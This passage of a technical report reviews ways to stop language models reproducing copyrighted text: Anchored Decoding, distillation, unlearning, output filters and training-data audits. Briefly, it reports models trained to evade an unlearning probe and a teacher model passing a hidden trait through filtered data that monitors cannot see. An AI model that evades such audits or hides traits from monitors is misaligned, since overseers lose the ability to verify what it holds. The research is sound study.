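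*Anchored Decoding*, a method by Jacqueline He and colleagues, combines a safe model with a strong one. In their tests, models trained only on licensed text were much less accurate than these combinations. The models wrote short biographies, and a checker looked up each claim. Comma got 16% of its claims right. TinyComma, a smaller model with 1.8 billion weights trained on 169.5 billion tokens of the Common Pile, got 9%. Combinations of these models with much larger ones trained on unlicensed text reached about 50%. Most of that gap is probably due to size, since the larger models have at least ten times as many weights as Comma.

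The method writes a text one token at a time. It measures how far it strays from the safe model by KL divergence, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At each step it does the following:

1. Both models give a probability to every possible next token.
2. The program works out the budget for this token, the greatest divergence from the safe model that it will allow.
3. It finds the mixture that is closest to the strong, "risky" model without exceeding that budget.
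4. It draws a token from the mixture, then records how much of the budget the mixture used.

The mixture in step 3 is a weighted geometric mean,

p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^w × p_risky(token)^(1−w)

where w lies between 0 and 1. If the two models already agree closely enough, w is 0 and the program uses the risky model unchanged.

Suppose the risky model has memorized a sentence and gives its next word a probability of 0.99, while the safe model gives it 0.01. With a budget of 0.5 nats, the mixture gives the word a probability of about 0.22. With 3 nats it gives 0.77, and above about 4.5 nats the budget no longer limits the risky model. The mixture would produce ten such words in a row less than once in a million attempts at 0.5 nats, but about 7% of the time at 3 nats.

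Two refinements change how the budget is shared among tokens. The first, *banking*, carries any unused allowance over to later tokens. If the allowance is 0.5 nats per token and the first two tokens use 0.1 each, the third has 1.3 available. This helps with facts, where the models' predictions agree on most words and then differ sharply on a name or a date. But a run of easy words can also leave enough budget for a memorized one.

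*Prefix debt* works in the other direction. Before generating any text, the program picks the five prompt tokens whose probability under the risky model is highest relative to the safe one. The debt is the average of these five log ratios, and the allowance for each new token must offset it before the risky model can influence the text. With an allowance of 0.5 nats and a debt of 2, the first four tokens come from the safe model alone. The method restricts the start of the text because a prompt such as the opening of a famous novel makes the two models' probabilities differ sharply, and He and colleagues found that most copying starts early in a reply.

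Both models must normally divide text into the same tokens, so TinyComma was built to use the same vocabulary as Llama 3.1. With this matched pair, the procedure slowed the large model by only about 10%. For other pairs, the researchers run the same procedure on bytes instead of tokens.

### What the tests found

He and colleagues paired each of the two safe models with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, which makes six pairs. They prompted the models with passages from 16 novels that are in copyright and that language models have probably memorized. Six measures of overlap, from shared words to the longest shared string, went into one score:

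copying gap closed = (risky model's copying − method's copying) / (risky model's copying − safe model's copying)

A score of 100% means that the method copies no more than the safe model, which still copies a little because any two English texts share some phrases. The paper's main result is that the method closes up to 75% of the copying gap while nearly matching the risky model's quality. The next table shows each method's best quality at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. The first figure is the percentage of correct claims in biographies, and the second is a fluency score out of 5 assigned by another language model.

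| Safe model and risky model | Safe model alone | CP-Fuse | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma, Llama 3.1 70B | 9 / 3.0 | 20 / 3.21 | 53 / 4.02 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 3.1 70B | 16 / 4.1 | 23 / 3.75 | 52 / 4.23 |
| TinyComma, Qwen 2.5 72B | 9 / 3.0 | 18 / 3.26 | 48 / 4.27 |
| Comma 7B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 / 4.1 | 25 / 3.95 | 49 / 4.30 |
| TinyComma, Llama 4 Scout | 9 / 3.0 | 27 / 3.97 | 56 / 4.43 |
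| Comma 7B, Llama 4 Scout | 16 / 4.1 | 37 / 4.30 | 56 / 4.46 |

These are good results, but a quarter of the gap can remain, and a few long copied passages could go unnoticed in an average over six measures.

CP-Fuse, the older method in the table, also mixes two models with a weighted geometric mean. At each step it picks the mixture that minimizes the larger of its divergences from the two models. When the text so far is much more probable under one model, the weights shift towards the other, so a passage that only one model has memorized becomes hard to continue.

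CP-Fuse was unlikely to do well in this comparison. Its designers intended it for two models of similar quality, trained on separate halves of the data, with no protected work appearing in both halves. In the comparison, He and colleagues gave it one strong model and one weak one. Because CP-Fuse stays close to both models, the weak one lowers the quality of its output. When both halves are good, CP-Fuse has an advantage, because neither model has to be trained without protected works. But like CP, it fails for a famous novel that has copies in both halves. Anchored Decoding can handle such a novel as long as the safe model's data is clean, and only that one dataset needs checking.

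### An average limit and a worst-case limit

The main theorem of *Anchored Decoding* limits the KL divergence of the whole text. KL divergence is an average over everything the model might write, so this limit is much weaker than one on the maximum divergence.

Take a total budget of 5 nats and a protected passage that the safe model would write with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. Under a maximum-divergence limit, the probability of copying is at most e⁵ × e⁻¹⁰⁰ = e⁻⁹⁵, which is practically zero. Under the average limit, a probability p of copying must satisfy

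p ln(p / e⁻¹⁰⁰) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰)) ≤ 5

The first term is roughly 100p, so p can be as large as about 5.2%. (A simpler version of the bound, (5 + ln 2) / 100, gives 5.7%.) A model that reproduced the passage 5.2% of the time and otherwise behaved like the safe model would satisfy the theorem.

He and colleagues' version of the method is stricter than this, because the program tracks how much of the limit it has used as it generates each text. Suppose the passage's 100 nats of surprise are spread evenly over 50 tokens. To recite it, the mixture must favour the right token 50 times, using up part of the limit each time. A limit of 5 nats for the whole passage allows a probability of only about 0.31 per token, so the chance of getting all 50 right is at most about e⁻⁵⁹. The 5.2% figure applies only if nearly all the surprise falls on one token, which is rare in ordinary prose.

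This also explains Vijayavallabh's finding that copying begins when the budget per token roughly equals the passage's surprisal per token. At that point the program can follow the risky model at every step without exceeding the budget.

He and colleagues tested allowances from 0.1 to 20 nats per token in replies of up to 200 tokens, so the total budget ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. Vijayavallabh reported a median surprisal of about 159 nats for a 50-token protected passage. Even at the smallest budget, the average limit alone would permit copying such a passage nearly 13% of the time, and at 3 nats per token it would permit copying it every time.

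They also built a version that limits the maximum divergence. It gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. A developer who wants to quote a guarantee to a court would do better with this version and a small divergence budget. Neither version helps if somebody has the risky model's weights and runs that model alone.

### A student that reads only what a teacher writes

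In Anchored Decoding, the model that trained on the works still helps to write every answer. A closer imitation of the Phoenix procedure would use that model only to write the specification. A large *teacher* model would train on everything and then write new text, such as explanations, exercises and summaries. A filter would remove whatever matches a protected work, and a new *student* model would train only on the remaining text. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation and is already a common, inexpensive way to make smaller models.

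People can read, search and edit this specification, unlike a model's weights. But a filter that looks for matching wording will let through a detailed retelling of a novel, including its characters and plot. Phoenix's specification described only what a program did, whereas a description of a novel's characters may already contain protected expression. Paraphrases also contribute to memorization. Based on measurements by Shilov and colleagues, sixteen paraphrases might contribute as much as two to five exact copies.

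The law is also unsettled. Kandpal and colleagues left model-written text out of the Common Pile because no one has established whether text from a model trained on unlicensed works can carry an open licence. Training the student in a clean room also doesn't excuse copying in the teacher. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a teacher that had memorized protected songs would contain copies of them, although the developer could keep that model private.

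The best evidence that a student model can leave something behind comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues (2025). They first trained a reference model that had never encountered an unwanted skill, such as Korean in a model meant to know only English. They then trained two other models to imitate it, one that already had the unwanted skill and one that began with random weights. Both came to behave like the reference model. But after a little further training on the unwanted material, the model that had once had the skill quickly recovered it, while the new one learned it about as slowly as the reference model did.

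A model that appears not to have a skill may still hold it in its weights, but a new model trained only on its outputs doesn't acquire the skill. The researchers turned this into a method that suppresses the skill in a model, damages the weights with noise and retrains them on the suppressed model's outputs. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing. These experiments concerned skills, not the text of particular works, and they depended on the skill no longer appearing in the suppressed model's outputs.

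If a teacher model repeats text it has memorized, a student trained on its output can memorize that text too. Verna Dankers and Vikas Raunak (2025) studied this with translation models in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. Their students trained on a teacher's translations instead of the original human ones, yet produced exact copies of the originals 3.4% more often than models of the same size trained directly on them. On a stricter measure, which counts cases where a model gives the full translation after seeing only part of the source sentence, the students memorized 57% more.

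A student can pick up more of what its teacher memorized if it learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025), Freya Behrens and Lenka Zdeborová had a teacher memorize random labels, which can't be guessed from a pattern, and gave a student the teacher's probabilities for some of the examples. The student did better than chance on examples it had never been given, and in some settings got all of them right, because it had in effect reconstructed the teacher. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Matthew Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker with access only to a student can sometimes tell which items the teacher was trained on.

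A developer who wants a wall should therefore pass on text rather than probabilities, because a filter can check text. But even filtered text can transmit a model's traits, as *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, shows. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and used a strict filter to keep only lists in the required format. They then trained a student, which started as a copy of the same underlying model, on these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The lists contained no reference to owls, so a human monitor would have found nothing to remove.

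The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different underlying models. The researchers also proved that if two networks share their starting weights, a small training step on the teacher's output about any subject moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. Like the experiments with Korean, these results suggest that a clean-room student should start from its own random weights, not from a copy of the teacher or of the model the teacher came from.

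The owl preference is also much simpler than a chapter of a novel, and nothing in the study suggests that lists of numbers could transmit a chapter. None of these studies tested the full procedure, with a fresh student, filtered text and protected books that only the teacher had processed. A developer could test it by choosing books at random for the teacher's training data and measuring whether the student reproduces them more often than books the teacher was not trained on.

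## Removing or blocking memorized text after training

Developers often learn after training that a model reproduces a particular book, when it is too late to exclude the book from the training data. They can then try to remove the text from the weights, which researchers call *unlearning*, or leave the weights unchanged and block the text from reaching users.

### Retraining and editing

*Exact unlearning* means deleting the work from the training data and training again, so that the deleted items have no influence on the new weights. The obstacle is the amount of computation this takes. According to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), training Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million hours of GPU time, or five weeks on 2,000 processors, and every later removal request could mean another run. Some designs, such as FlexOlmo's withdrawable modules, make exact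 removal possible with less computation, but the developer has to choose them in advance. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to such a design.

*Approximate unlearning* edits the existing weights with a short round of extra training. The developer supplies a *forget set*, which is the text to remove, and usually a *retain set*, which is text the model should still handle well. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, most methods look for weights θ that minimize

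L_forget(θ) + α × L_retain(θ)

The first term penalizes the model for still predicting the forget set well, the second penalizes it for doing badly on the retain set, and α sets the balance. The methods differ mainly in the first term:

- *Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training backwards. Each update makes the next token of the text less probable instead of more probable. Without a retain set it can ruin the model.
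- *Preference-style losses*, such as negative preference optimization (NPO), adapt a technique for teaching chatbots to prefer some answers to others. They treat the text as a rejected answer and compare its current probability with its probability under the original model. The pressure weakens as the text becomes less probable, which makes a collapse less likely.
- *Representation methods*, such as one called RMU, change a chosen layer in the middle of the network so that its response to the forgotten text resembles random noise.

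### Testing against a retrained model

Unlearning succeeds if the edited model behaves like one trained without the text to be removed (the forget set). Researchers can check this on a small scale, where retraining is practical. In a common test, they fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on the Harry Potter novels and on fan-written encyclopedia pages about them, then use the unlearning method to remove the novels. They compare the result with a model fine-tuned on the fan pages alone.

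One score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the model continues a passage in the original words. The original model scores 99.8. The reference model scores 14.3, because any plausible continuation shares some words with the real one. On questions about the novels, the reference model scores 28.9. A perfect method would match the reference model, scoring about 14 on continuations and 29 on questions, not zero.

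*SAUL* (2026), one of the newest methods, scores 0.00 on wording and 0.77 on questions. Its model answers questions about the novels far worse than a model that never trained on them, and its knowledge of the fan pages, which it should have kept, fell from 66.9 to about 48. The wording score is a good result for a developer who only wants the copying to stop, but it isn't evidence that the model now behaves as if it had never trained on the books.

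Low scores can also come from a weak test. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about postcodes with nonsense and so earned a perfect score for forgetting. A preference-style method appeared to remove 82% of the birth years in its forget set, but only 3% stayed forgotten when the researchers changed the method for choosing tokens. *Leak@k* (2025) explains why the usual tests, which check only the most probable answer, miss so much. If random sampling produces the first token of a forgotten answer, the model becomes much more confident about the rest.

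Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined the internal activity of 398 publicly available models that eight unlearning methods had edited to forget facts about invented authors. They asked each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them. When a model did not give the name, they translated the activity of its middle layers into words and checked whether the name ranked among the top ten. They scaled the results so that 0 matches a model that never trained on those authors and 1 matches the original model. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above 0. The best method, NPO, had a median of 0, while RMU's was 0.88.

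Models with higher scores relearned the forgotten facts faster under further training, though the score could not predict which facts would return. The researchers also trained models directly to lower the score. This lowered it, but more of the forgotten knowledge came back afterwards, so the training had taught the models to evade the measurement. A developer who tunes a model until it passes a known audit may have the same problem. But the study tested short facts, and a long passage might leave different traces.

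*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods and found none that could make a model forget texts while also preserving its abilities, leaking little about what the training data contained, and giving outsiders evidence of deletion they could verify. It proposes a method that creates a measurable difference between the original and edited models on the forgotten texts, then hides that difference from ordinary users. An auditor could use the difference to confirm that the developer had applied the method to those texts, but not that the weights no longer hold enough information to reproduce them.

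### Text that returns after rounding

Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, a step called quantization. For N bits, the gap between the values that a weight can take is

Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a largest weight of 200. With 4 bits the gap is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to 0. With 8 bits the gap is about 1.6. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 5, 8-bit rounding preserves the change, but 4-bit rounding turns both values into 0 and erases it. Unlearning usually makes small changes because large ones damage the model's other abilities.

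The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on the Harry Potter test. The middle columns show how closely each model reproduced the wording of the novels, and the last column gives its unrounded score for knowledge of the fan pages. In the combined methods, the developer either kept training the model on the retain set or kept its predictions on that set close to the original model's.

| Model | Wording, full precision | Wording, 8-bit | Wording, 4-bit | Knowledge kept |
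|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions kept close | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| NPO, predictions kept close | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 |

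At full precision, two of the edited models reproduce about as little of the wording as the retrained model does. After 4-bit rounding, they reproduce most of it, while the retrained model's score stays at 13.6. Before rounding, models edited with methods that protect their abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding, they retained 83%.

Rounding the weights can undo light edits, but larger edits can withstand it. When Zhang and colleagues made bigger changes to the most relevant parts of the network, the wording score for one NPO variant stayed at 0.0 after rounding. But for one gradient-ascent variant, scores for truthfulness and factual knowledge fell to nearly zero. *KUDA* (2026) reports that a method for changing internal representations mostly kept its effect when the weights were rounded to 8 or 4 bits.

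Protecting unlearning against the rounding of a model's weights may make it easier to reverse. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes putting the edit into a small set of added weights. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that models unlearned this way were especially easy to restore by further training.

### Text that returns after further training

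Many companies adapt a model to their own needs by training it a little more. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that Yi-6B's score on the forgotten material fell from 78.90 to 0.00 after gradient ascent and returned to 78.21 after more training. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, rewording the questions and adding examples to the prompt did not restore the score. If the extra training data contains the forgotten text, recovery is weak evidence that unlearning failed, because the model may be learning the text again.

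Hu and colleagues found that further training can bring back unlearned text, even when the new training data contains none of it. They trained a Llama 2 model to memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned the excerpt, and then trained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. When given the first half of an 80-word passage, the model then produced continuations much closer to the original wording than it had after unlearning, and some were verbatim. The test used only 15 passages, which the researchers had deliberately made the model memorize. When they used RMU as the unlearning method, they could restore the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not to complete sentences.

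Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that a dataset's topic matters less for reviving memories than it had seemed. An earlier comparison had given datasets on related topics more training steps than unrelated ones. When the number of steps was equal, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler revived answers about Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

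They then used invented authors to separate the effect of topic from that of sentence form. The models had to forget ten authors, and the test questions asked for those authors' full names. Some models then trained on other facts about the same authors, and others on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The name questions brought back the forgotten names much more reliably. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, the other facts restored nothing, while the name questions restored the answers within a few updates. The name questions did not contain the forgotten names, so the model must still have held them. Rewriting the forget set in many different sentence forms before unlearning made recovery much harder.

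Resistance to further training can be misleading too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, after modest training, two RMU variants regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and computer security. Several models that regained little had lost their general abilities, so there was not much to recover.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides the best evidence that removed information isn't always easy to recover. Its method removed facts on five topics from a model, which was then retrained on two of them. Even after 1,000 steps of retraining, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three topics, and rounding its weights restored nothing. The tests are small and concern facts rather than long passages.

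### Finding the text to remove

The experiments so far begin with a known forget set. An author who asks a developer to remove a book can supply the book, but can't list every place where its words occur in the training data. Jha, Allouah and colleagues studied this problem with 4,616 hit songs and 50 books in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026). They found the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one collection, and their examples of stray copies include a program file, a Baltimore newspaper report and a food review. Morgan Wallen's song "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a web snapshot from January 2025 already contained all of it, with some 50-word stretches occurring more than 10,000 times.

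A developer who searches for the wrong text can also remove too much. For example, a song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so when trying to remove the song's lyrics, the developer might make the model forget lines that anyone may use.

The researchers chose 50 works that each model could reproduce, collected a forget set by keyword search, and applied a preference-style method to remove the works. Averaged over six models, the number of extractable passages fell by 21.4% for the requested works and by 23.4% for works not targeted for removal. When the researchers instead used the exact passages from the test as the forget set, the models could reproduce almost none of the requested text, but they also lost much other text, and some lost general ability. A developer may therefore be unable to remove only the requested text, even when they know exactly which passages to remove.

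### Removal and suppression are different goals

Bogen and colleagues argue that people wrongly treat two goals of "unlearning" as one. *Removal* takes the influence of particular training data out of the weights, while *suppression* stops certain content from appearing in outputs. Most methods for language models, including those that edit the weights, only suppress content. Bogen and colleagues think these methods have more in common with the training that makes chatbots polite than with removal.

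Suppressing memorized text in a model's outputs does not settle whether the weights still contain it, which matters wherever courts treat weights as a possible copy. Removing the text from the weights does not control outputs. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, but it can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of the character, taken at places such as Disney World. Retraining a model without Disney's own pictures would therefore not stop it from drawing the character.

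Broader removal can also erase lawful material. To stop a model from drawing anything too similar to Mickey Mouse, the developer might have to make it forget other cartoon mice. Developers cannot use removal or suppression to separate parodies from substitutes for the original, a distinction that even courts find hard to make.

Their argument also bears on using a retrained model as evidence, as NEC used an outside engineer. Other copies of the removed text may remain in the data, and Bogen and colleagues add that training involves randomness, so two models trained on the same data can answer the same prompt quite differently. A difference between a model trained on a novel and one trained without it may therefore have nothing to do with the novel. Training several models with the novel and several without it would separate the novel's effect from chance, but it would multiply the cost that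 made retraining impractical.

They doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance and suggest that judges and lawmakers treat it as a reasonable effort with limited benefits.

### What alignment training hides

Alignment training, which teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse some requests, also reduces copying. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) used 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors to test whether it removes memorized text. They counted a word as reproduced if it fell within a run of at least five words matching the book, combining many outputs for each passage and ignoring phrases already in the prompt.

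Ordinary GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of a book on average by this generous measure, and never more than 26 words in a row. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on a harmless writing task, using books that were not in the test. The fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some test books, with single passages of more than 460 words, although the prompts contained no text from those books.

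The headline figure may include ordinary phrases because it counts runs as short as five words. When the researchers trained on one author and tested on others, 77% of the reproduced text was in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. But 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* appeared in GPT-4o's output in runs of at least 50 words, which chance cannot explain.

Several controls help to identify the cause:

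- Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels released text by more than 30 unrelated authors, and five random pairs of authors gave similar results. The models were therefore not just learning one writer's style.
- Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*.
- Machine-written stories produced only slightly more overlap in the same test, and almost no long passages. The writing task alone is therefore not enough.
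- Comparing outputs with unrelated books put the overlap expected by chance well below the main results.

Liu and colleagues conclude that real books restore the model's access to text it memorized in pre-training, because the model had probably already trained on similar books. The machine-written stories were also much simpler in style than a novel, which may explain part of the difference.

The most direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its weights from before and after alignment. The pre-alignment version reproduced up to 92% of a book, including a passage of 2,680 words. The aligned version reproduced 10.5–24.5%, but fine-tuning raised this to 49.7–80.3%, which shows that much of the text was still in the model after alignment.

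The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through OpenAI's and Google's own services, so keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent this kind of recovery if the company also sells fine-tuning.

### Output filters

Some of Gemini's scores in that study were lower because a separate program blocked its answers. The system often returned an empty response with a notice that it had detected recitation, and the notice gave the name of the book. Because the filter is outside the model, it continues to work after fine-tuning changes the weights.

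Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* how to build a filter for an entire training set:

1. Go through the training data and record every run of ten tokens, or only those that occur more than once.
2. Store the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a recorded entry but sometimes reports one that was never recorded.
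3. Each time the model proposes a token, check whether it would complete a recorded run.
4. If it would, exclude that token and choose another.

For 800 gigabytes of text, the table took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only repeated runs and 40.5 gigabytes when it held all runs. Unlike unlearning, blocking the recorded runs guarantees by design that no output contains one.

A filter resembles the lawyer's review of the specification in a clean room. Both compare a text with the protected original before the text goes further, so someone or something on the inside must have the original. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that a system needs information about Spider-Man to recognize and block him. Liu and colleagues infer from Gemini's notices that Google keeps copies of the books for its filter, though a compact index might be enough.

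However, an index finds only matching strings, so it misses paraphrases, translations and borrowed plots that the lawyer, reading for protected expression, could catch. Ippolito and colleagues found that when exact matches were blocked, models still produced near-copies with a spelling mistake, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". They estimated that counting near-copies could double the measured amount of memorization, but warned that their similarity score is imprecise.

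A filter also misses any work that isn't in its index, and it can let through long passages of that work because the model may have memorized all of it.

### GitHub Copilot's filter

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's optional filter, which blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous routine from the game *Quake*, but not when the preceding code used French variable names.

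According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's filter can now be set either to discard a matching suggestion or to show it with a link to the source and any licence. The filter compares about 150 characters of the suggestion and the code around it with an index of every public repository on GitHub. GitHub says that fewer than 1% of suggestions match. It has also announced that Microsoft offers the same check to other developers through its Azure service.

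The documentation lists several gaps. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it may lack new code. It may also lack public code that its owner deleted before the last refresh, though a model could have trained on that code. Copilot doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered, and some Copilot products only show references to matches and can't block them. GitHub does not explain how close a match must be, so the French variable names might still get through.

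Showing the source of open-source code, unlike blocking the code, lets the programmer give the credit that many open licences require.

### The case for suppression

Alignment and filters work well for most chatbot users, who aren't trying to extract a novel, as the 26-word maximum for ordinary GPT-4o shows. A company that runs its own service also controls most of the ways memorized text returned in these experiments. It can keep the weights private, test the model after rounding its weights, and either refuse to sell fine-tuning or filter the outputs of fine-tuned models. It can also add a work to the index soon after an author complains, whereas retraining would take weeks.

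Control alone doesn't make the safeguards complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out three quarters of the first Harry Potter novel for other researchers in 2025, even though Google had a recitation filter.

Imperfect safeguards may still count in court. Liu and colleagues note that US judges accepted Google's scanning of millions of books partly because its security against leaks was "impressive". In 2025 the US Copyright Office similarly said of AI training that effective limits on output make one fair-use factor weigh less heavily against the developer. Liu and colleagues add that, as extraction methods improve, protection that once supported a fair-use defence may stop being good enough, so the developer would have to keep testing and strengthening it.

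## What an auditable claim of non-reproduction would need

Safeguards against copying help a developer in a dispute only if somebody else can check that they work. Nobody can check the claim "our model does not copy", because it doesn't specify which works it covers, how copying is measured, or what test could prove it wrong.

### The parts of a claim

To make a claim that others can check, a developer has to settle seven points:

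| Point | Too vague to check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Works | "Copyrighted content" | Named editions, with the full text on file |
| Similarity | "Does not copy" | No run of 50 words with five or fewer changes |
| Users and prompts | "In normal use" | Prompts drawn at random from one month's traffic |
| Version | "Our model" | A numbered version, stating whether filters, fine-tuning and rounded weights are covered |
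| Bound | "Very rarely" | At most one reply in a million |
| Confidence | "Extensively tested" | 95%, with the sample size and the calculation |
| Checker | "Internal review" | A named outsider with access to the data, weights or logs |

Developers can easily forget to state which version of a model their claim covers. Fine-tuning can cause a model to output memorized text that it did not output before, so a claim tested on the standard model may be false for a customer's fine-tuned copy.

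The evidence needed depends on whether the developer claims that the model had no access to a work, that its weights contain no copy of it, or that its outputs will not reproduce it.

### Searching the training data

To show that a model had no access to a novel, a developer needs a record of everything the model trained on, including text written by other models and the training data of any earlier model whose weights the developer started from. Somebody then has to search all of it for text from the novel.

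Search at this scale now takes fairly modest computing resources. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index from the same sorted list of suffixes that deduplication programs use. The full list takes up several times as much space as the text, so they kept only every 32nd entry, together with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can work out the rest. The index is 44% of the size of the text. One machine indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days, and the researchers estimate that all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. Counting a short string takes less than half a second, and a string of 1,000 characters takes up to 25 seconds.

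Xu and colleagues used the index to check whether test questions had leaked into web data. They looked up a 50-character string starting at each word of a question, and called the question "clean" if fewer than 20% of the strings appeared in the data. An auditor could search for a 100,000-word novel the same way with about 100,000 lookups. But a dataset containing nearly a fifth of the novel would pass the 20% threshold, so the auditor should report which passages matched as well as the total.

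*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the longest strings in a model's reply that occur word for word in its training data, keeps those made up of the rarest words, and shows up to ten training documents that contain each one. It searches the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models in about 4.5 seconds per reply. A company that keeps its data secret could run the same program and show an auditor the results. The researchers warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the output.

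Both systems find only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in tests on program code, OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each renamed variable broke the matching string, and the short pieces that remained occurred in many unrelated files. A search that finds no match therefore shows that the novel's wording is absent from the data, but a translation or a detailed retelling could still be there.

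### Proving that the record is complete

An index covers only the files the developer hands over, and a developer who had trained on a pirated library could leave that library out. An auditor could repeat the training run from the record, but this would take as much computing as the original.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper check. The developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and the copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints. The check then works as follows:

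1. A program computes a fingerprint of the whole dataset and uses it to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily find a second dataset that fits the same run.
2. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint predicts the data just before it unusually well. Models briefly overfit to what they have just processed, and invented checkpoints lack this pattern.
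3. The auditor looks for sudden jumps in the weights between checkpoints.
4. The auditor repeats the training for a few suspicious segments and compares the results.

In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, the new tests added about 1.3% to the computing used for training, not counting the repeated segments. They detected when a developer had spliced two training runs together or skipped part of the declared data.

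Extra data is harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for texts that nobody has declared. Choi and colleagues secretly added program code amounting to 5% of one segment, and repeating that segment exposed it. Each segment held about 490 million tokens, so the added code came to about 25 million, nearly 200 times the length of a 100,000-word novel (about 130,000 tokens). They acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

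The auditor also sees the data and the weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed a similar check for models trained on a public data trust, but predicted that commercial concerns would make developers reluctant to reveal so much.

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs, could remove this objection. If it covered every training step, it would also catch one undeclared novel, because the novel would change the computation. But these proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' small experiment would take six months. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025)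 reports a faster time for another system, tens of seconds for a network with 10 million weights, but large language models have thousands of times as many.

*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a method for tying a model's answers to an authorized dataset without proving each step of training. This could help a hospital show that its model learned from approved records. It is less useful for proving that a novel was not in the training data, because undeclared data could enter during the training steps that the proof doesn't cover.

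Hardware offers a third approach. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of which program it is running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that keys built into the processors can sign a record of the software at the start, and a further key can sign all data loaded afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that such a record might show that a developer did not use a prohibited dataset, but objects that the technology did not yet work across several graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), published four months later, describes machines that encrypt the links between their processors and can sign a statement covering the whole arrangement. This partly answers the objection,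 but a large training run needs thousands of processors.

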